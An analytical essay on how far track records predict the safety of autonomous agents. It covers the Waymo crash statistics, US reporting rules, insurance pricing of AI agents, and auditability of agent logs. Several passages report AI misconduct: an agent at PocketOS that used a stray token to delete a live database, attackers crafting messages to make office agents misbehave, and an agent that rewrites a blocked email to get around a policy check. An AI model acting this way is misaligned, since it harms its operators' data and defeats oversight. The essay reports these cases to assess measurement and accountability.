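Missing results mislead less if readers know how many there are. Suppose an operator registers 100 jobs and reports on 80, of which 76 succeeded. The operator can truthfully advertise a success rate of 95%. A reader who knows about the other 20 can work out that the true rate is between 76%, if they all failed, and 96%, if they all succeeded. An operator whose missing jobs went well can narrow that range by reporting them.

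## How long must a record be before it predicts anything?

An operator can report every job honestly and still have too short a record to rule out a rare disaster. Suppose an agent has finished 3,000 jobs without once deleting a live database. If every job carries the same chance p of such a deletion, and the jobs are independent of one another, the chance that n jobs all go well is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

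If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this comes to 5%. A higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so 1 in 1,000 is the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives a shortcut for any long record without failures, which statisticians call the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 jobs on average has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 jobs without deleting one, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes it from an agent that never does. Each failure increases the number of jobs required. To support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an agent needs about 4,700 jobs if it has failed once and 6,300 if it has failed twice.

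A buyer may care more about the next batch of jobs than about the underlying failure rate. Under the Beta rule, an agent with n clean jobs will complete m more without a failure with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean jobs, an agent has a 91% chance of completing the next 300 without a failure, but only a 50% chance of completing the next 3,000. So a clean record is a good guide only to a much shorter run of future jobs, unless the buyer has other reasons to trust the agent.

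### Why 3,000 jobs may count as 30

The agent at PocketOS was able to delete the database because it found a token in an unrelated file. Suppose a record contains 3,000 clean jobs, 100 for each of 30 customers, and the danger depends entirely on how each customer stores its passwords. The record then contains 30 independent tests, and it supports only the claim that fewer than about 10% of customers are at risk.

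Running more copies of an agent adds jobs to its record, but not necessarily new conditions. A thousand copies that each do three jobs on the same afternoon all face the same software, outages and prices. When conditions change, they may fail together. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The millions of miles driven under working signals had been a poor test of how the taxis would handle an outage.

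A change of task has a similar effect. If only 30 of the 3,000 jobs involved a live database, a buyer who has one should use n = 30, which again gives a bound of about 10%.

Updates shorten the record further. An operator that does 3,000 jobs a year and updates its agent every month has about 250 jobs per version, which is enough to claim "below 1.2%". A reader who thinks the versions are similar could count each of the other 2,750 jobs as a tenth of a job. That would bring the total to 525 and the bound down to about 0.6%, but the one-tenth weight would be a guess.

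The updates also form a record. If twelve in a row have done no harm, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one does harm is still 22%. Replaying old jobs in a test environment is faster and could give a new version 3,000 results in a day. But the test environment would have to include the hazards of the real one, such as the stray token at PocketOS, which nobody there would have thought to include.

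### The 275-million-mile target

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any autonomous agents in the physical world. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives:

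3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about twelve and a half years.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, a pace Waymo had already exceeded, they would have passed 275 million in July and reached roughly 360 million by early December.

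To meet the target, a fleet must drive the full distance without a death. The California State Assembly counts two deaths across all the crashes that self-driving companies had reported to the federal regulator since 2021, but it does not name the companies or say who was at fault. A fleet with two deaths on its record would need to drive about 580 million miles to support the same claim.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi that operates in only a few cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compiles figures for the urban areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Human drivers there were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but human drivers at that average rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance.

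### Waymo and human drivers

Researchers got better evidence by counting harms that are more common than deaths. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is its own study of 56.7 million miles, which Kusano and colleagues published in 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers did, and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

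Waymo has since applied the same methods to all its miles up to June 2026:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for error in the human figures. Waymo takes those figures from police records for the same areas, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes people do not report to the police. Its own count of serious injuries may be slightly low, because it lists a crash as "unknown" until it gets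 the police report.

Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, paid for their study, which they have submitted to a journal. They started with 1,692 federal crash records and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, such as a car scraping over road debris. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 159 crashes met that standard, even counting the doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

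Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%), partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt.

Even 50 million miles of driving were too few to compare some of Waymo's crash rates reliably with those of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that estimate is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Its overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes.

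These intervals understate the uncertainty because the result also depends on the choice of human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The two figures cover different periods, and Teoh and colleagues included quieter parts of the Bay Area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is about 76% lower than the human rate by their figures and 90% lower by Waymo's. A reader can be confident that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than average drivers would have, but less confident about how many fewer.

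Both studies use mileage reported by Waymo, but a 68% advantage would disappear only if the company had driven less than a third of that distance.

Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence, because an injured stranger has a reason to file one. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers, adjusted for where they drove. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically significant.

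Swiss Re did the work with Waymo, which published it in 2024 and still describes it as "in peer review". Liability claims also leave out some crashes. A driver who runs into a stationary Waymo car has little ground for a claim against the company, so the crash may appear in the federal data but not in the claims.

Waymo's early safety record predicted its later one well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a Waymo study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found an injury-crash rate 80% below that of human drivers. After 271.3 million miles, several new cities and many software updates, the rate was 82% below. But this was one company's success, and a reader in 2023 could not have known that the updates would go well.

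Waymo approves new software by testing each release against its own safety criteria, not by relying on past miles. After the release is on the road, it uses the crash record to check whether that process worked. Its long record is therefore mainly evidence about how the company develops and tests its cars, and only partly about the version driving today.

### What US companies must report

These studies were possible because federal law requires companies to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if its driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

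The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report other crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report only crashes in which its car was the sole vehicle or hit something. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

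The amendment makes long-term comparisons harder. Before it, companies also had to report minor bumps in which another driver hit their stationary car. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore be due to the new threshold rather than safer driving.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The first two would be the most useful for prediction. Outsiders need the first to tell whether an update fixed a problem, and the second to tell whether the car failed at the job it was designed for.

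Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions they read had some text blacked out, and that some had nothing left. They do not name the companies responsible, but Waymo must be one of them, because it accounted for 488 of the 736 crashes they analysed. Some of the deletions may protect people's privacy rather than trade secrets. The deletions did little harm to this study, which dropped only two crashes for lack of a usable description, but the researchers want NHTSA to forbid companies from blacking out entire descriptions.

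### Crashes without miles

The federal order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other companies publish very limited figures or none. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to know how often those companies' cars crash.

Waymo's figures in the IIHS study cover two years and 63 driverless crashes, which was not enough to show whether the cars had improved. Crashes nearly tripled, from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but the count alone is misleading because miles driven more than quadrupled, from 9.1 million to 40 million. The crash rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. That fall could still be luck, because with so few crashes the 95% interval runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise.

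A count also mixes serious and trivial events. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported to NHTSA, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

Incident rates can also mislead when the incidents and the miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 self-driving incidents per million miles, but counts incidents from several states and miles from California alone. It compares this with a national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, while warning that the two are not fully comparable. The comparison needs care partly because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles. Waymo calculates that in 2022 the US had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the crashed-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet.

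NHTSA does not plan to fill the gap soon. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a programme for producing normalised statistics. The agency kept the reporting rules unchanged in May 2026, although it intends to make the order a permanent regulation.

### California drops its disengagement reports

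California asked companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles, but it paired them with a poor measure of safety. The companies also had to report every "disengagement", when the technology failed or a test driver took over for safety reasons. In February 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles published reports covering more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026).

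A company with cautious test drivers would record more disengagements than one with reckless drivers and the same software, and a company could report fewer by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. The reports also covered only cars on testing permits, so they left out Waymo's commercial service.

On 28 April 2026 the state adopted rules that end these reports. Companies must instead report total miles, system failures, and each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to drive it away. These rules cover commercial fleets as well as tests. For cars on testing permits, companies must also report hard braking on faster roads, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. A numerical threshold leaves a company less room for judgement than a driver's decision to take over. Hard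 braking is also much more common than crashes, so a pattern shows up sooner, but it helps predict crashes only if the two are linked.

The same rules require a company to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before it can test a car without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That distance is too short to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash supports only the claim that the car crashes fewer than 60 times per million miles, a limit about fifteen times the human rate in the IIHS study. The rules sensibly also require a detailed safety case.

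### What office and trading agents lack

A mile is a crude unit of work, but every car company can count miles the same way. An office agent's job might be renaming a file or moving a whole database, and an operator can lower the agent's failure rate per job by splitting one job into ten. A count of risky actions, such as commands the agent ran with permission to delete live data, would be more useful.

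People outside the company also notice most serious crashes. Victims, police officers and insurers keep their own records, and hiding a crash from NHTSA risks a large fine. If an office agent puts a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, nobody may find out, so an apparently clean record of 3,000 jobs could contain dozens of such errors.

An agent's record is also hard to compare with human performance. Police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades on the streets where self-driving cars now operate, but there is no similar record of how often engineers delete live databases by mistake. A buyer might learn that an agent does so once in 20,000 jobs and still not know whether to prefer a person.

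Waymo controls its cars and software, and chooses the streets where they drive. PocketOS's agent depended on Anthropic's model, Cursor's software and Railway's servers, any of which could change without anyone retesting the others. Office agents also face attackers who search for a message that makes them misbehave. The rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance, so it doesn't hold when someone has found a reliable way to cause them.

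Trading agents are easier to evaluate in some respects, because their results are exact and immediate and a market index can serve as a benchmark. But the results of many trades can depend on a single turn in the market, as they did in Alpha Arena, and a count of failures ignores their size. Suppose a strategy gains $1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $2,000 on the other. It loses about $1 a day on average, yet it has a 50% chance of going 700 trading days, nearly three years, without a loss.

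Office agents can build a record faster than cars, because a popular one can do thousands of jobs in the time a taxi takes to cross a city. Its provider could publish, for each version, how many customers gave it access to live data and how many of them had data deleted without their approval. If this happened to none of 3,000 customers with separate systems, a similar customer could conclude with 95% confidence that its own risk over the same period was below 1 in 1,000, as long as the provider would have heard about every deletion.

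## Can insurers price an agent from its record?

An insurer that knew an agent deletes data for fewer than 1 customer in 1,000 would still not know what to charge. It would also have to estimate how much each deletion costs and how likely many customers are to claim at once, and determine who is legally responsible.

An insurer calculates expected claims by multiplying the failure rate by the average cost of a failure. If 2% of jobs fail and each failure costs $10,000 on average, the insurer expects to pay $200 per job. It charges more than that to cover its expenses and the risk of a bad year.

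An agent's record mostly helps insurers estimate how often it will fail, because the cost of a failure depends heavily on the customer. The same delete command is harmless on a test system and ruinous on a live one without backups.

Which insurer pays depends on which company is liable. PocketOS's policy might have covered its lost data. A rental firm could have claimed against PocketOS, which could then have tried to recover the money from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway. Depending on the contracts between them, a $10,000 failure could cost any one insurer the full amount or nothing.

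### How much a clean record should count

For a new agent, an insurer can start from the average failure rate of similar agents. Experience rating then adjusts that estimate as the agent builds up its own record:

estimate = Z × own failure rate + (1 − Z) × class failure rate, where Z = n/(n + K)

Here n is the number of jobs in the record, and Z is the record's credibility, between 0 and 1. K is the number of jobs at which the agent's own record and the class average get equal weight.

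Suppose the class rate is 2%, K is 500, and an agent has done 100 jobs without a failure. Z is then 100/600, or one sixth, and the estimate is:

(1/6 × 0%) + (5/6 × 2%) ≈ 1.7%

The perfect record lowers expected claims only from $200 to $167 per job. After 3,000 clean jobs, Z would be 0.86 and the estimate would be 0.29%.

The right K depends on how much agents differ. It should be large if nearly all of them fail on close to 2% of jobs, because a short clean run is then probably luck, and small if some hardly ever fail while others fail often, because the same run is then better evidence that an agent is reliable. The Beta rule is a special case of this formula, with a class rate of 50% and a K of 2. Starting each newcomer with 49 imaginary successes and one failure is equivalent to a class rate of 2% and a K of 50, and the estimate would then fall to 0.67% after 100 clean jobs. An insurer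 needs data on many agents in the class to choose K sensibly, and it can't interpret one agent's history until it has done so.

For rare disasters, a short record has almost no effect on the price. If the class rate is 1 disaster in 10,000 jobs and the credibility constant K is 10,000, then 100 clean jobs lower the estimated rate by about 1%.

### Risky customers and careless ones

Suppose half the operators have expected losses of $100 a year and the other half $500. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least $300. The safer operators may leave at that price, and the insurer must then charge the rest $500. Economists call this adverse selection. Records can prevent it by letting the safer operators prove that they deserve a lower price.

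Operators with bad records will try to hide them, but an insurer is in a stronger position than most readers of a public registry. It can refuse to quote a premium until it sees the logs of every agent the operator runs, and an operator that lies on its application risks losing its insurance.

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss. An insured operator may stop paying engineers to review its agent's work, or give the agent riskier jobs. Insurers usually respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by raising the price after a claim, through experience rating. An operator can avoid the higher price if it can start again under a new name. For example, an operator whose agent has a 3% failure rate would gain from a new name that the insurer priced at the class rate of 2%. Changing names is harder with an insurer than on a public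 registry, because the insurer signs a contract with a company, not a cryptographic key.

According to CSIS, the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist.

### When many agents fail together

Independent losses average out across many policies, but losses from a shared model do not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. A bad update from one of them could affect thousands of insured companies at once. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and reversed it a week later. A fault at a single customer can also lead to many claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of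 a miscalibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run and causes thousands of identical claims.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers whose claims average $1,000 each in a normal year. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in a shared model raises the average to $50,000. The long-run average is $1,490 per customer per year. If the insurer charged that amount, it would collect $14.9 million and owe $500 million in the bad year. Signing up ten times as many customers would multiply both figures by ten.

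Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove the general result. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here q is the chance of the shared fault, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average claims without and with the fault. In the example, the standard deviation stays near $4,900, more than three times the average claim, no matter how many customers the insurer has.

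Agents' records are a poor guide to this risk, because all of them may be clean until the update arrives. To estimate the risk, the insurer needs to know which model each customer uses and whether the customer can switch to another. Trout and colleagues note that most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another provider, which limits the damage.

For now, insurers control the risk by setting low payout limits and excluding losses that start in the underlying model. To apply that exclusion, an insurer has to show that the model, not the customer's own software, caused the loss. Its investigators might run the same prompts on the model alone, then check the customer's instructions and the documents the agent retrieved. They need logs to do this, so the logs can determine the outcome of a claim even if they had little effect on the policy's price.

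### Trace-economic underwriting

Xu and colleagues propose using traces for pricing as well, through a method they call trace-economic underwriting. They price each combination of customer, task and trace, because the same model can be harmless at one company and very costly at another.

Their software sorts each action in a trace into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying. It scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the logs would link it to a loss. The first score multiplies the rest, so reading a file adds no risk. The software then combines the scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to get the expected payout:

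L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

- **p** is the chance of a loss that could lead to a claim.
- **v** is a discount for losses that are hard to trace to the agent.
- **ρ** is the share of the loss that the customer keeps.
- **S** is the size of the loss, **D** the deductible and **C** the most the insurer will pay.
- **E** means the average over all possible sizes of loss.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a $30,000 loss, the chance v that the customer can prove a claim is 0.9, and the customer bears 20% of the covered loss. With a deductible of $2,000 and a limit of $20,000, the expected payout is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $288. Better logs raise v, and therefore the fair premium.

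In a worked example, an agent repairs code that handles dates and then changes a live database without a trial run. The database change creates nearly all the risk. The software estimates a 22% chance of failure and sets a premium of $12,324 for a possible loss of $29,200. The paper assumes an engineer could review the job for $80, so no sensible customer would pay that premium. The premium is more useful as a signal to stop the agent and ask for a review.

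The price in the example is also sensitive to details. The paper's rule gives extra weight to the riskiest fifth of an agent's steps, which is two of the ten here, but the calculation uses only the riskiest one. If it used both, the chance of failure would be about 13%.

### Why the pricing result is partly circular

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated jobs. When every customer paid the same price, the average pricing error was $17,700. Pricing from traces reduced it to $569.

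The simulator drew a hidden failure rate for each job and generated the trace's risk scores by adding a little noise to that rate. It then calculated the correct price by multiplying the same rate by the average loss for that kind of task. Traces predicted the correct price well because the risk scores and the price both came from the hidden rate. The result shows that the method can recover a strong signal if one exists, but not that real traces contain one.

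Much of the improvement may be possible without traces. Under the single price, simulated customers with low-risk work overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while those with financial work got a subsidy of up to $55,000. These amounts match the differences between the expected loss across all tasks, $19,900, and the expected loss for each type, which ranges from $300 for documents to $75,200 for finance. An insurer could therefore remove the subsidy by charging a different price for each type of task.

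The second test used 1,000 real traces of coding agents. The software requested a review when the expected savings exceeded the review's cost. This led to reviews of 18.8% of jobs and cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler policy, which stopped the agent before any deletion, database change or payment, led to reviews of 25.7% of jobs and an average loss of about $5,000 in the worst 5% of cases.

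The test used real actions, but the researchers used rules to assign a hypothetical dollar loss to each trace and assumed how much of it a review would prevent. The comparison between the two policies is therefore more informative than the 72% figure. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels they checked without changes, but they were judging whether the rules were reasonable and had no actual claims to compare them with.

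The researchers also tested their risk score on 5,000 real coding traces, without using the invented losses. Given one failed job and one successful job, the score ranked the failed job as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful but much weaker than the simulation suggests, and most failed coding jobs would never lead to a claim.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an insurer cannot collect comparable records for an agent that might do anything. In their simulations, accurate prices were not enough to keep an insurer solvent. Even with information from traces, premiums usually fell short of claims unless they included a large charge for extreme losses, which drove many customers away.

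### Do records go stale too quickly?

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers cannot rely on past losses alone. They point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then, few customers still use the agents that the data describes.

They would still use past incidents to estimate what failures cost, and they want the industry to collect enough claims data to estimate how often failures happen. Until then, they recommend estimating the chance of failure by testing the current version of each agent on realistic tasks, and the worst likely loss by having experts attack the agent. Insurers would repeat the tests regularly, share data on incidents, and monitor their customers' agents through the companies that supply the models.

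The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which CSIS lists among the early specialist insurers of AI. AIUC also maintains AIUC-1, a standard that requires agents to pass tests every quarter. The report discloses that three of its authors work for AIUC, although its author list shows four. Others work for insurers or for the broker Aon, which would also benefit from a larger market. AIUC would gain if insurers came to prefer tests to records, though these interests don't make the argument wrong.

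Old data is a serious problem for small operators and rare disasters, but less so for the common failures of a popular agent. Suppose a result loses half its value every four months. An agent that does 100 jobs a month could then never have a record worth more than about 630 current jobs, so with K at 500, its credibility could not exceed 0.56. An agent that does 10,000 jobs a month would reach 0.99. The assumed half-life may be too short, because the length of the tasks an agent can do does not measure how often it fails.

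AIUC itself estimates that reported incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, which suggests that failure rates do change quickly. Trout and colleagues warn that the data is noisy. If the estimate is right, an insurer still using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as were reported. A current record would have shown the improvement, and the monitoring that Trout and colleagues recommend would collect such a record privately. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on old claims data than to using performance histories.

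An insurer can test an agent before it has any customers, when it has no record to examine, and can create dangerous situations that seldom arise in practice. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very few accidents to learn from, but they employed engineers who inspected the plants. Trout and colleagues report that these insurers expected about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government study had estimated one every 20,000.

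But tests can miss hazards like the stray token at PocketOS. An insurer also has to find out which tests predict losses, a task Trout and colleagues assign to the market's early years. It can do that only by comparing test scores with what the agents did afterwards. Records can also hold up better than the argument suggests, as Waymo's early crash record did through years of software updates.

The report's evidence for monitoring is mixed. It notes that the best quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average, and attributes this partly to careful selection and monitoring of customers. But the best quarter is defined as the insurers with the lowest share, so luck alone would produce some gap.

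Anaesthesia is a better example of what shared data can do. In the United States, malpractice insurers gave their confidential claims files to a joint project, which studied them and published safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances must have contributed, but specialists widely regard the project as a major cause.

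US law already allows insurers to pool claims data. Trout and colleagues say that competition is the main obstacle, because each insurer hopes its own data will give it an advantage. A pool of incidents would also need to include how much customers use their agents, because insurers can't calculate an incident rate without it, just as they can't calculate a crash rate without mileage.

### What insurers cover in late 2026

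Many American insurers base their general liability policies, which cover harm to other people, on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives the descriptions supplied by ISO's parent company, Verisk:

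| Clause | What it excludes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Lyons reports that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can produce text, images or code. The definition covers today's agents as well as chatbots.

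More than 60 insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI in 2026, according to CSIS, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers with approval may not have used the exclusions yet, though a lawyer whom Jergler quotes thinks the requests will probably lead to adoption. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions already in force in August.

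Other policies still don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September report which found that this is true of most insurers' wording, so customers may have to fight over whether a loss is covered. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, argues that many companies have lost their cover for AI without buying a replacement.

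A few insurers offer explicit AI cover, usually up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. CSIS reports that CFC added AI to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million and wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block dangerous actions, and insure the remaining risk. All of these insurers get their evidence directly from the customer or the product rather than from a public record.

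It is hard to judge whether their prices are right. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that agents had no completed claim histories. They checked their assumed losses against 31 public events, many of them data breaches or software failures that involved no agent. The list includes $812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer the wrong fare policy, and $460 million for Knight Capital, whose trading software malfunctioned in 2012.

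### Who would benefit from a public record?

An insurer can price an agent without a public record, because it can demand private traces from the operator and get the class rate and K from pooled data.

A rival insurer has more to gain from seeing an agent's record than the current insurer, which already has it. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 jobs without a failure under its first insurer, which now estimates its failure rate at 0.29%. If each failure costs $10,000, that insurer expects claims of about $29,000 over the next 1,000 jobs. A rival that knows only the 2% failure rate for that class of agent expects $200,000. The first insurer could therefore charge $190,000 and still keep the customer. If the rival could see the record, competition would bring the price down.

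The operator can achieve this with a private record, as long as it can take the record elsewhere and a rival insurer can check it. It could give the rival a copy of its logs, with hashes that the first insurer had held throughout, and a signed list of its past claims. Insurers already provide such lists, called loss runs, to business customers.

Buyers benefit less from insurers' private records. A buyer might learn that an operator has $50 million of cover, but that does not reveal how often its agent fails. Insurers could publish failure rates from their pooled data. They have a financial reason to measure those rates accurately, since they lose money if they misprice cover, but less reason to publish them accurately, particularly if bad figures would hurt their own customers.

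Victims may be worse off if only the insurer can see the record. The operator's insurer has to pay if the victim's claim succeeds, so it has a reason to dispute it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers bury damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Even if the logs stayed private, publishing a hash of them before the dispute would let a victim who later obtained them through a court check whether they had been changed.

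## Does a public record make anyone answerable?

A victim who obtains an agent's logs through a court and confirms that nobody changed them knows what the agent did. To hold anyone answerable, the victim must also show that the action broke a rule and that a particular company or person is responsible for it. Somebody must also have the power to order compensation or impose a penalty.

At PocketOS, the delete command, the token and the result were all public within days, but those facts did not settle which of the four companies involved was at fault.

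### Making a promise checkable

Zhao uses the invented case of the emailed document to show how a record can establish that someone broke a rule. The firm promises that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot check this promise as worded, because it does not specify what counts as approval, whether one approval can cover several documents, or which emails and dates it applies to.

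Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. In the rewritten version, the firm claims that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email, and the firm's authorization server must issue the permission.

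The new claim is narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and one approval can cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Both might surprise a customer who had read only the slogan.

Three records settle the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records approvals, and the mail gateway records deliveries. Other teams run the server and the gateway, so the agent's team cannot edit those two records. The firm's agent account sent four relevant emails:

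| Email | Agent's log | Approval log | Gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cites an approval | Approval of the same recipient and file, four seconds before delivery | Delivered | Met the policy |
| Second, to the press | Only a confirmation in the chat window | Complete, with no approval | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| Third | Cites no approval | Missing for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |
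| Fourth | No entry | No approval | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to contradict the claim about March. Without it, an auditor could not tell whether the claim was true, because the third email may have had an approval that was lost with the server's records, and a person may have sent the fourth from the account they shared with the agent. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every delivered email to an approval and know that no email could bypass the gateway. The agent's signed log would not be enough, because a signature does not show whether entries are missing.

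Evidence that contradicts a claim does not settle who is to blame. The employee whose account confirmed the press email may have wanted to send it, or may have clicked without reading. Even a formal approval would not prove that the employee understood the document. Zhao warns that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to trust the agent automatically, and suggests that they approve a defined batch instead.

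Zhao has not tested the method on a real firm. For now, it is useful for showing a firm what to record next time. For example, if the gateway had logged which program sent each email, the auditor might have resolved the fourth one.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues ask what a whole agent system must record before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They name five properties, each of which answers a different question:

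- Action recoverability: what exactly did the agent do, and with which arguments?
- Lifecycle coverage: what happened around the action, including retries, approvals and handovers to other agents?
- Policy checkability: do the records contain every field needed to decide whether the agent followed a rule?
- Responsibility attribution: which people, agents and tools led to the action?
- Evidence integrity: could anyone have changed the records unnoticed?

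Lifecycle coverage matters because a single action can look innocent without its history. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. Someone reading a log of only the final email could not tell whether the agent had fixed a problem or found a way around the rule.

Nian and colleagues argue that most systems are far from auditable, citing an automated scan of six prominent open-source agent projects. The scan reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Only 134 findings were in the scan's highest confidence tier, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it measured security rather than auditability. A project could have many such flaws and excellent logs, or the reverse. The count suggests careless engineering, but it does not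 show how often an auditor would fail to reach a verdict.

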